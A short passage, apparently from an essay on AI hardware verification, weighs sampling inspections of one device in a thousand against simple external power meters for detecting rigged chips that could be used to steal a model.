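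Aarne and Petrie also propose that experts take apart one finished device in every thousand. If a factory had rigged 1,000 devices, the experts would have a 63 per cent chance of examining at least one. But a single rigged device would go unexamined 99.9 per cent of the time, and one may be enough to steal a model. External sensors avoid part of this problem. Like the circuit for testing warheads, a power meter can be simple enough for both sides to take apart.
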